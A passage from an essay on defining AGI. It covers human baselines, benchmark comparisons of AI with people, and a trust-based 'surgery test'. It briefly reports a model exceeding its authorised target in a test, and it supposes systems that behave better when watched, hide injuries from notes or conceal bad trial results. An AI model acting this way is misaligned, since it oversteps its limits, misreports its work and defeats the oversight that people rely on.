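| At or above the median in all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
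| In the top tenth in all ten | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 620 |

If ten skills are independent, the share of people in the top tenth for all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so the expected number of such people on Earth is less than one.

Basic mental abilities do tend to go together, so the second column is more realistic for them. It assumes that skills follow a normal distribution. A correlation of 0.5 then means that each score is the sum of two equally variable parts, one shared by all ten skills and one separate for each skill. If the median is zero, a person is above it in a skill whenever the shared part is greater than minus the separate part. Reversing the sign of a normal variable centred on zero doesn't change its distribution, so a person is above the median in all ten skills if the shared part is the largest of eleven equally distributed random numbers. The chance of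 that is 1 in 11.

The top tenth has no such shortcut. The share is

∫ φ(z) Φ(z − 1.81)^10 dz

where z is the shared part, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The 1.81 is the cut-off for the top tenth (1.28) multiplied by √2, because each score adds two parts. The integral comes to about 0.16%.

Many more people meet the standard if one failure is allowed. The share of people at or above the median in at least nine of the ten skills is about 1 in 93 if the skills are independent and 2 in 11 if they correlate at 0.5. This matters for the DeepMind scale, which probably doesn't require a general system to pass every task.

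The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and probably too high for professional skills, because anyone who has spent ten years learning surgery has had less time to learn law. With ten professions instead of ten mental abilities, even the median requirement would exclude almost everyone, because hardly anyone has trained in more than two or three.

A standard can be set at human level for each skill but be far above any individual when the skills are combined. A system could be more broadly capable than every person alive and still not meet it. One that did would have a range of expertise closer to a well-staffed university's than to any one person's. The standard can be useful, but "human-level" is a misleading name for it.

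Hassabis denies that human abilities are as uneven as those of AI systems. In Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026), he points to systems that win gold medals in mathematics Olympiads but make mistakes in elementary mathematics, whereas he says human experts don't get trivial problems wrong. His example concerns unevenness within one skill, rather than between skills as in the calculation. Taken literally, his claim is too strong, since experts do make slips, but percentiles can miss the kind of unevenness he describes. A system could reach the 90th percentile on a mathematics exam by solving the hard problems while failing some of the easy ones. Testers who want to know whether it resembles an expert would have to score the easy questions separately.

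### Should a definition include most humans?

Hendrycks and colleagues build their test around humans because they are "the only existing example of general intelligence". If that is right, a definition under which most people lack general intelligence is wrong about the one example everyone agreed on. Such a definition can also mislead the public. "Not AGI yet" suggests that a system is less capable than an ordinary person, but under a strict definition the system could outdo ordinary people at nearly everything. The word "superintelligence" already exists for systems beyond the best humans.

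Todd replies that beating randomly selected humans isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. Todd also thinks the bar should mark the point where AI stops being a tool that makes workers more productive and becomes more like an addition to the workforce, which could lead to much faster economic growth. Morris and colleagues similarly expect job displacement to become a likely risk at the Expert level, as AI becomes able to replace workers in more and more industries.

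The reply establishes the right standard for each job, but it doesn't show that a single system has to meet the standard in every job, just as we don't expect an accountant to perform surgery. A decent argument for requiring breadth is that a developer can run many copies of the same model and sell them to every employer at once, so it makes sense to compare the model with a workforce. But this argument supports using that comparison to measure when AI could replace workers. Someone who wants to know whether a system has the kind of general ability that people have should use a standard most people can meet.

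A compromise is to compare the system with ordinary people who have had some training in the task. Many adults have never used a spreadsheet, but most could learn to in a month. This standard would count most humans as generally intelligent without giving a system credit for beating complete novices. It also fits the idea that people are general because they can learn many jobs rather than because they already know them. The compromise doesn't work as well for surgery, where a month of training is far too little and many people would never become good enough. The definition would also have to specify the length of the training.

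### How testers measure people

Whichever group they choose, testers need a human baseline, meaning the results of real people on the tasks they give the system. Burnell and colleagues' protocol gives people and systems the same tests under the same conditions, and it requires a single score for each person in each faculty. The simplest method is to combine a person's results on all the tasks in that faculty. A more sophisticated method is item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability together, so a correct answer to a hard question can be more informative than one to an easy question.

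Researchers cannot always test people and systems under identical conditions. People read text by eye, while a language model receives it as data and does not have to recognise letters. Burnell and colleagues therefore require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

Recruitment affects the result most at the top of the scale. In a sample of 1,000 people, only about ten are in the top 1%, so a few unusually talented volunteers could noticeably move the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise as testers recruit more people, so a sample can't prove that a system is better than every human. This is easier to show in chess or Go, where decades of competition have identified the best players.

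Testers also change the comparison group when they decide whose results to keep. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites a comparison of how many actions GPT-6 Astra and the median human took in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. That median excludes players who got stuck. This is sensible for measuring efficiency, because the number of moves someone makes before giving up doesn't show how many they would need to solve the level. But excluding those players would be a bad way to find out what share of people a system outperforms.

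How participants are paid affects how hard they try. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, attentive people might score anywhere from 50% to 90%, evenly spread, with a median of 70%. If the fee is the same regardless of their answers, some participants may click at random to finish quickly and score about 25%. If a third of the sample does this, the median drops to 60%. A system that scores 65% would then be above the human median, although it does worse than most people who tried. A bonus for correct answers should reduce the guessing. Testers could also remove suspected guessers, but they might remove people who tried and found the test hard, which would make the median too high.

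Time limits can favour either side. A short limit helps a system that answers in seconds, whereas a person might need a week for a difficult proof. But giving both sides an hour may not be equal treatment, because a developer can run many copies of a model during that hour. Majumdar's resource budget therefore includes computation, memory, practice attempts and tool use as well as time. There is no obvious way to convert an hour of human work into an amount of computation. Testers could compare costs in money, but then a system's result would improve whenever computing became cheaper.

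Tools make an even bigger difference. A commenter on Todd's essay was sceptical of all human comparisons because human ability can vary by orders of magnitude with the tools and time allowed. A mathematician can do more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with Mathematica, a program that does algebra and calculus. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the system. Morris and colleagues leave open which tools people may use, including whether they may use AI, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because people would otherwise be driving with some of those aids.

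Comparing the system with people who may use AI tools makes sense for practical decisions, but the bar rises as the tools improve. If programmers may use the best available AI, a new system has to beat a programmer using last year's system. If they may also use the new system, it can match them only when they no longer add anything to what it does alone.

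## How do current systems compare with people at digital work?

Leading systems score from under 1% to about 85% on several tests built from work that people do at a computer. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers count as success.

### Assignments and freelance projects

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark, comes closest to measuring the "economically valuable work" in the company's charter. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they considered occupations in which at least 60% of tasks are digital and picked those that earn the most in total wages. That gave them 44 occupations, including film editors, compliance officers and real estate brokers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 assignments based on their own work. The average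 assignment takes an expert seven hours, and a few take weeks.

For 220 of the assignments, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models overused dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. The main result is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work or called it a tie.

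The best model on GDPval in 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, a predecessor of Astra, and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted.

GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is the share of comparisons with professionals that it won or tied, not its percentile rank among them. A model could win 85% of comparisons by being slightly better than a typical professional almost every time, and still be well below the best ones. Counting ties as wins also raises the score slightly. If experts called 10% of comparisons a tie, a second professional who was exactly as good as the first would score 55%.

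Even so, 84.9% is far above what an equally good professional would get. The comparison group was also demanding, because OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.5 matched experienced professionals on these assignments. It can't show that the model matched the top tenth, because nobody ranked the professionals against their peers.

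The comparison also can't show that a model could do the workers' jobs. Each request contains all the context the worker needs, whereas an estate agent, for example, may have to find out what buyers really want. The worker also gets only one attempt, with no conversation. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve a lot of unwritten knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. They found that models did worse when given less context.

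*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents on whole freelance projects and asked whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's work. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The best GDPval score around the same time was 47.6%.

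The 2.5% result is nearly a year older than Astra, so it is weak evidence about what current systems can do. It is much better evidence of how much the tests differ, because models of the same generation looked almost equal to professionals on one and almost useless on the other, although both used real paid work and human judges. The Remote Labor Index compares models with freelancers who sell such work, or at least with those whose work was good enough to deliver to a client.

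### Operating a computer

GDPval's judges looked only at finished work. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate a desktop computer through a long office task by clicking, typing and moving between programs. Its 108 workflows take people a median of about 1.6 hours. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), they take an AI agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version of the benchmark, and most require information from at least two applications or services.

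*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes software for running agents on long tasks, reports two scores for these workflows. Binary accuracy is the share of workflows the agent completes in full, while partial accuracy also gives credit for unfinished ones. The two scores can differ widely when a workflow has many parts. If an agent gets each of 20 separately graded parts right 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average partial score is 95%, but it completes only 36% of workflows (0.95^20).

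OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a score that gives partial credit for unfinished workflows. Astra could have completed anywhere from none of the workflows, if it left something undone in each, to 72.6% of them, if it made no progress on the rest. Neither extreme is likely. OpenAI's table does not give the completion rate, which would matter a lot to an employer who has to find and fix the missing part of each unfinished workflow.

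OpenAI also used only the workflows that run without internet access. In its simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with a human median of 1.6 hours. These times aren't directly comparable, because the human median covers the full set of tasks and Astra left a quarter of its work undone, which would shorten a person's time too. The human median also doesn't measure how often people make mistakes, so on its own it can't support a claim that Astra is as good as an office worker at these tasks.

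*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers much more specialised work. Over 250 industry experts helped develop its more than 1,000 tasks, which span 55 professional subfields. Its designers used the US government's classification of occupations to choose the fields, and left out physical industries. Agents work in real software on Windows and Linux machines. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that graders then compare the agents' output files with hidden reference answers. Some graders are fixed programs and others use a judge.

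On the hardest tier of tasks, common combinations of model and harness achieved a full pass less than 1% of the time on average in June 2026. OpenAI's figure for Astra three months later was 59.3%, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The June figure and Astra's score can't be used to measure progress over the summer, because the June figure is an average over many systems on the hardest tasks, while Astra's is one system's score with no tier specified.

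The two figures may measure different things. According to *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their own running time, the benchmark scores each task from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and only a 1 is a full pass. OpenAI labels its OSWorld 2.0 result as a partial score but does not label the 59.3% that way. If the 59.3% includes partial credit, Astra fully passed a smaller share of the tasks, perhaps far smaller.

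The comparison group is also less clear for Agents' Last Exam than for GDPval. A full pass shows that a system met a standard that people in the industry helped set. To compare the system with those people, testers would need to know how many of them would pass under the same conditions. Many professionals might fail tasks from their own field if they had to produce exactly what a hidden reference requires.

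### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games measure how efficiently a player learns to do something new, and they contain no recognisable work. They test this because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had memorised every profession's manuals could do well on GDPval and still not meet this definition.

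ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games, in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that general knowledge would help little. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what the goal probably is, and plan a route to it. Moves made while exploring count, as do those made while carrying out the plan.

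For each level the system completes, its score depends on how many moves it needed:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of moves. A system that matches the baseline gets full marks, one that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and doesn't finish the other two earns 6/15, or 40%. A system that beats the baseline on a level can earn slightly more than full marks for it, which helps make up for a weak level.

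ARC Prize first used the second-best player's number of moves as the human baseline. Because one lucky choice early in a game could make that standard unreasonably strict, it switched to the median player among those who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the tests behind the baseline, in which 458 people came to a centre in San Francisco, got one attempt at each game, and received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved.

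ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it, not that people scored 100%. For the 25 public games, ARC Prize lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. Everyone who tried the easiest game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. Some people might have solved more games with more time, since they attempted about nine in a 90-minute session.

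OpenAI has published a better estimate of human performance, though the company has an interest in the result. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders used the official game logs to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness, which has OpenAI's context features. Both scores come from 55 unpublished games that are considerably harder than the public ones.

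Even Astra's lower score is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and Astra got it on harder games. In the adapter harness, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games. The comparison group was drawn from people in San Francisco who came to the testing centre, so it may not represent the general public.

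Astra cost more than people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its participants roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. In ARC Prize's definition, "as efficiently as a human" refers to how much experience a system needs, so a system can meet it at 26 times the price.

### Is 62.7% or 99.9% the right score?

In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness was making its models perform worse than they could. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it (a feature it calls compaction), and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

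ARC Prize replied that common settings keep the comparison between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Before the launch, it had also hired researchers to build special harnesses using three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize reasonably concluded that people can put so much of their own intelligence into a harness that the score stops measuring the model.

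That objection doesn't apply very well to Astra's 99.9%. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising a long session are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products, and they helped on games OpenAI had not seen. They also make the test more like the human one, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. So 99.9% seems the fairer figure for a comparison with people.

Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing it with other models because it came from the standard harness. Many news reports instead compared its 99.9%, from a different harness, with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that TNW had made this mistake in its own coverage. The improvement from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in the same harness is still very large.

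ARC Prize accepted that Astra had surpassed human efficiency on the benchmark, but it did not call Astra AGI. One of its reasons was that the games are narrow. They have a fixed format, the same move always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal, whereas much of the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra hasn't done yet. The first reason is stronger, because "any skill a human can" acquire includes negotiating a lease and calming a frightened child, and no score on these grid games could show that a system can learn those skills.

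### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Result | What the percentage counts | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | Comparisons the model won or tied | Experienced professionals, on fully specified assignments |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | Projects a client would accept | Freelancers who sell such work |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% (Astra) | Partial credit, offline tasks only | None by quality; a median human time for the full set |
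| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% (Astra) | Score on expert-sourced tasks, possibly with partial credit | A professional standard, with no percentile |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% and 99.9% (Astra) | Efficiency in moves, squared | The median member of the public who completed each level |

Task length explains some of the differences in this table. Errors accumulate over a long task, which is why METR measures the length of task a model can complete. But Astra scores lower on OSWorld 2.0 than an older model does on GDPval, even though OSWorld 2.0's tasks are much shorter.

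A more important difference is that GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, which may also contain mistakes, while Agents' Last Exam compares it with a reference. If a model leaves one mistake in a spreadsheet and the professional left two, an expert choosing between them for GDPval will probably prefer the model's. The same spreadsheet could fall short of a full pass on Agents' Last Exam because it differs from the reference. GDPval's method is therefore better for deciding whether a system is as good as people, while that of Agents' Last Exam is better for deciding whether anyone can use the result without checking it.

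The Remote Labor Index also compares the system's work with a human's, but its judges decide whether a client would accept the work. A client wouldn't pay for a video with a corrupted final minute, even if the music and editing were good enough to earn plenty of partial credit on a test that allowed it. A client would also reject work with a missing file, and in GDPval, Gemini and Grok often failed to provide deliverables they had promised.

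The quality of the brief also matters. In OpenAI's GDPval, models received every relevant document and a precise request. In an ordinary office, workers also have to discover that a request is ambiguous or that a colleague has the latest figures. OSWorld 2.0 tests a little of this, because some tasks require the agent to ask a simulated user for information or permission.

Judges introduce their own errors. Two GDPval experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. In LongHorizon-Harness's tests on OSWorld 2.0, the same language model powered the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. If the model misinterprets a request in one role, it might well do so in the others, so the evaluation could miss the error.

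Finally, developers often evaluate their own models. OpenAI ran or reported the newest figures for GDPval, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam, and its Astra announcement gives each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. Choosing the best of several noisy results raises the score, even if nobody intends to mislead. TNW reports that a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publishing it. Astra's reported rate of invented facts on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch.

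OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It published GDPval with a competitor's model in first place, which suggests it didn't design the test to flatter itself. But outside testers got less impressive results for Astra. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own evaluations, gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced. Astra gained about 80 points, on the Elo scale used in chess, on a test of long knowledge work and lost roughly as many on another test that weights tasks by their economic value.

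## What does it mean to define AGI by trust?

An employer can't tell from any of these scores when it would be safe to stop checking a system's work. The trust-based definition depends on that judgment. Informally, a system is AGI when we would be right to let it operate on a patient, or take a drug from idea to use, without anyone checking its work.

"Would be right" means that the definition depends on whether a system deserves trust, not on whether people actually use it. A hospital could hand its operating theatre to an unsafe system without making that system an AGI, and a safe system would qualify even if every hospital refused to use it.

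A fairer reading of "nobody checking" is that the system needs no more checking than a competent professional in the same job. If we took the phrase literally, we would have to trust a machine more than we trust the best human experts, whose work is checked. Nurses count a surgeon's instruments, and colleagues review deaths afterwards. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the trial results. Under the fairer reading, the regulator would still examine a drug developed by the system, but nobody at the company would review the system's choice of molecule or its trial design.

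### Similar tests

Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, proposed in its article *Toward a Definition of AGI* that AGI arrives when "it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". He compares AI to a growing child, whose parents can leave it alone for seconds, then minutes, then hours. He likes the definition because anyone can observe whether people switch their agents off. He thinks such an agent would need abilities that are hard to define, such as learning from experience and choosing useful goals. It would also have to be safe and reliable, or users would worry about harm and costly mistakes.

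Li, in *The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly*, classes this as a measure of trust because it depends on whether we can leave the system running. It measures trust indirectly at best, since people also leave things running when mistakes do little harm. A reader of Shipper's essay pointed out that servers and fridges are always on. An agent that looks for cheap flights all day could be worth the electricity even if its owner would never give it a credit card. Cheaper computing could also make more agents worth running without making any of them safer.

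An agent can also run continuously while people constantly check its work. In Every's *After Automation* (2026), Shipper reports that AI had answered 95% of his work emails for several weeks, but that he still reviewed his email. He writes that "we're nowhere near" continuous agents, because even agents that people can reach at any hour are idle much of the time.

Gary Marcus puts reliability into the definition itself. In 2022 Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. He defined it as flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" at least match those of humans. Shane Legg said he was happy with this. To settle the bet, Marcus listed five tasks, of which a single system would have to manage at least three:

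- follow a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives
- reliably answer similar questions about a novel
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert
- turn published mathematical proofs into a symbolic form suitable for automatic checking

Marcus was especially worried about unusual situations, for which AI systems have little training data. His example was a Tesla that crashed into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport after its owner summoned it. Such failures are a good reason not to base trust in a system on its average score. But the five tasks mostly test skill. A system could pass the film, novel and proof tasks with little at stake. The programming task also demands more reliability than people usually have, since hardly any programmer writes 10,000 lines without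 a bug.

In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* (October 2025), Marcus called his definition "extremely close" to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which he had signed. But their definition requires "versatility and proficiency" and leaves out reliability, which a proficient lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel lacks. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written by Marcus and co-authors in February 2026, described the original meaning of AGI as "robust, flexible competence", which is closer to what he wrote in 2022.

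In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed two jobs for robots as a broader replacement for Turing's test. One is caring for an ageing man for ten or twenty years. The robot has to tell a used tissue from a sock on the floor, understand the man when he starts to forget words, and lift him safely when he is frail and perhaps confused. It also faces decisions that have little to do with skill. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor, Brooks expects a robot with human-level intelligence to weigh his privacy against his welfare and be able to explain its choice.

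This comes closest to the surgery test, because the family leaves the robot alone with someone it could badly injure. The other job Brooks describes tests trust less. A planning system designs a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one. A bad design could kill patients, but the clients question the system about its reasons and ask for changes, so they might catch mistakes.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" in a podcast (*Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, 2025). An employer takes on a contractor for one or three months and then decides whether to hire them. If the employer says yes and the contractor turns out to be a machine, the machine passes for that job. Mann would repeat this for a basket of jobs, weighted by money. A system that passed for about half of the basket would count as "transformative AI", a term he prefers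 to AGI because it describes effects on society. He says he didn't invent the test. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test", which *robo habilis* quotes. It measures progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Mann's version adds an employer who could lose money by choosing badly, which does involve trust. But employers supervise most of the people they hire and can dismiss them, so hiring someone takes much less trust than leaving them alone with a patient. A three-month trial is also too short to show how the contractor handles an emergency that comes up once in ten years. And because the employer thinks the contractor is a person, they may assume that someone who can interpret a difficult contract can also count its pages. That assumption is reasonable for a person but much riskier for an AI system.

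The informal test also resembles Keep the Future Human's description of full AGI as working "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". The surgery test is about whether a system needs oversight to avoid hurting anyone. A system might need that oversight even if it could finish its work without it.

### What it takes to trust a system

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper about trust between people, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. By this definition, a manager who reads every email her agent drafts doesn't trust it very much, even if she is pleased with the drafts.

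"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" argues that people judge someone's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability depends on the task, so you might trust a surgeon with your knee but not with your tax return. Benevolence means wanting to do you good, apart from any personal gain. Integrity means keeping to principles you accept.

A surgical robot could be highly skilled and still be untrustworthy. If its developer had trained it to maximise the hospital's income, it might operate on people who only needed physiotherapy. It might also nick an artery, repair the damage and leave the injury out of the notes. Counting successful operations would not reveal either problem.

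In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See base trust in machines on performance, process and purpose, which they link to ability, integrity and benevolence respectively. Performance is what the machine does and how well, process is whether it works in a way that suits the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Asking about purpose avoids the question of whether a machine can mean well, but designers' intentions are weaker evidence about systems that learn their behaviour in training. For example, OpenAI presumably didn't want GPT-5.6 Sol to go beyond its authorised target, but without its usual safeguards the model often did so in OpenAI's own test.

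Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do. In their terms, a system passes the surgery test when calibrated trust in it is high enough for people to let it work alone.

Part of working alone is knowing when to stop and ask for help. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes testing this in a simulated office, where the system processes documents according to a job manual. In a small share of cases, some of the manual's rules conflict, and the system should ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. In the easiest version, the instructions name the conflicting rules and explain what to do about them. In the hardest, they only tell the system to follow the manual, so it has to notice the conflict itself.

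### When is it right to stop checking?

How reliable a system must be depends on what happens when it fails. Let B be the benefit if it succeeds on its own and L the loss if it fails. Let A be the value of the supervised alternative, for example a surgeon who directs the system, after subtracting the cost of her time. If the system succeeds with probability p, letting it work alone is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than the alternative when

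pB − (1 − p)L > A

Adding L to both sides and dividing by B + L gives

p > (A + L) / (B + L)

The table shows the success rate a system has to exceed when B is 1.

| Loss from a failure (L) | Alternative worth nothing (A = 0) | Good alternative (A = 0.8) | Nearly ideal alternative (A = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 98.2% | 99.91% |
| 100 | 99.01% | 99.80% | 99.990% |
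| 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.98% | 99.999% |

Even when there is a good alternative, a system that does routine office work could fail almost one time in ten and still be worth trusting to work alone, if a failure is only as bad as a success is good. If a failure is a thousand times as bad as a success is good, as a death during minor surgery might be, the system can fail only about once in 5,000 operations. If an operation has 100 independent steps that all have to go right, each step has to be even more reliable, with a success rate of about 99.9998%. According to Li, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks the usefulness of agents depends more on such "nines of reliability" than on their best performance.

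The threshold also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a passenger on a ship with no surgeon will die without an operation. Doing nothing is then as bad as a failed operation, so A equals −L and the threshold is zero. We would be right to let almost any system try. To exclude cases like this, we have to assume in the surgery test that a competent surgeon is available.

Even with a surgeon available, the rule could oddly fail a system that passed last year and hasn't gotten worse, because A and the threshold both rise as AI tools make supervised surgery better or cheaper. If checking is so cheap and effective that A is at least as large as B, even a system that never fails isn't worth letting operate unsupervised. Marcus dislikes definitions of AGI based on profits or lost jobs because they mix facts about wages and capital with facts about cognition. His objection applies here too, since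 a surgeon's pay affects A.

One solution is to ask separately whether the system is as safe as a competent surgeon and whether it makes sense to use it unsupervised in a particular hospital. The hospital has to answer both questions, but the definition of AGI depends only on the first.

The rule applies only to the cases a system takes on, so a system that recognises its limits can pass with a worse overall record. Suppose a system would fail in 500 of 10,000 operations if it attempted them all, a success rate of 95%. It refers 1,000 difficult patients to a human surgeon, including 499 of the 500 it would have failed. It then fails once in the other 9,000 operations, a success rate of 99.99%, which is enough even when L is 1,000 and A is 0.8.

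Surgeons refer patients to each other, so handing off some cases shouldn't disqualify a system, but the definition needs to limit how often that can happen. The company Every uses a customer-service agent called Fin, which closed 81 of 202 conversations without a human in one week in May 2026. That is useful, but few people would consider someone a surgeon if they passed 60% of their operations to a colleague.

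p must be the success rate when nobody is checking. A scalpel's success rate is the same whether or not anyone is watching, but a system that can tell when people are watching might behave better when they are. This is one reason integrity matters as well as ability.

### What the surgery test combines

The surgery test combines at least six things into a single pass or fail result, so a system could have five of them and fail because it lacks the sixth.

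| Requirement | How a system could fail on this alone |
|---|---|
| Skill | It can remove an appendix but has never managed a heart transplant |
| Reliability | It can do every operation, but loses one routine patient in fifty |
| Physical dexterity | It knows exactly where to cut, but its robot arm shakes |
| Good conduct | It recommends operations that patients don't need |
| Liability | No insurer will cover it, and the law is unclear about who pays for its mistakes |
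| Public acceptance | It is safer than human surgeons, but patients won't agree to it |

A pass would therefore be impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because a better robot arm could turn it into a pass without any change in the system's intelligence. Reporting the six results separately, as Burnell and colleagues do with their ten faculties, would be more informative.

Liability and public acceptance aren't properties of the system. A new insurance law, for example, wouldn't make the system more intelligent. We should probably leave public acceptance out of the test, which should establish whether we would be right to trust the system. Brooks may well be right to expect that people will have to like robots before they let them into their lives, but people could like a robot that might drop them. Liability is more complicated, since a patient has a good reason to refuse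 an operation if nobody would pay for her care after a mistake.

In drug development, the system could hire a laboratory to do the physical work, so dexterity matters less and good conduct matters more. Over several years, the system would have to decide whether to stop a trial when a few volunteers fall ill, and whether to report disappointing results that could end the project. A skilled but dishonest system could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

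### Whose trust counts?

The "we" in "we would be right" might be the patient, the hospital, the developer or the public, and they don't all have the same amount to lose. Suppose a death harms a hospital, through compensation and lost reputation, 100 times as much as a successful operation benefits it. For the patient, the loss is 1,000 times the gain. Both have an alternative worth 80% as much as a successful operation. The system would then have to succeed in more than 99.80% of operations for the hospital to be right to use it, and more than 99.98% for the patient. If it succeeds in 99.9%, the hospital would be right, by its own calculation, to use a system that the patient would be right to refuse.

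People can also disagree about what counts as good conduct. If the robot tells Rodney's daughter about the wet pyjamas, she may trust it more while he may trust it less. Making the robot more capable would not resolve this, because they want it to follow different principles. Brooks adds that as Rodney declines, the robot may have to change whose instructions it mainly follows. Somebody has to decide when that change happens, and Rodney might not agree with the decision.

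Under Shipper's definition, the person who runs the agent makes the decision, and under Mann's test, the employer does. That is reasonable when they bear most of the consequences of a mistake. In surgery the patient bears them, which is a strong reason to use the patient's threshold. Most patients can't assess the evidence, though, and a nervous patient might refuse any system, however safe. A regulator could decide on their behalf, as long as it weighs a death by what the patient loses rather than by what the hospital loses.

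## How much evidence would justify removing human oversight?

Suppose a regulator adopts the patient's threshold and lets a surgical system work alone only if it fails in fewer than one operation in 5,000. The regulator can only estimate the failure rate by counting failures over a limited number of operations, and a system with no failures may just have been lucky.

### Trials without a failure

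If a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

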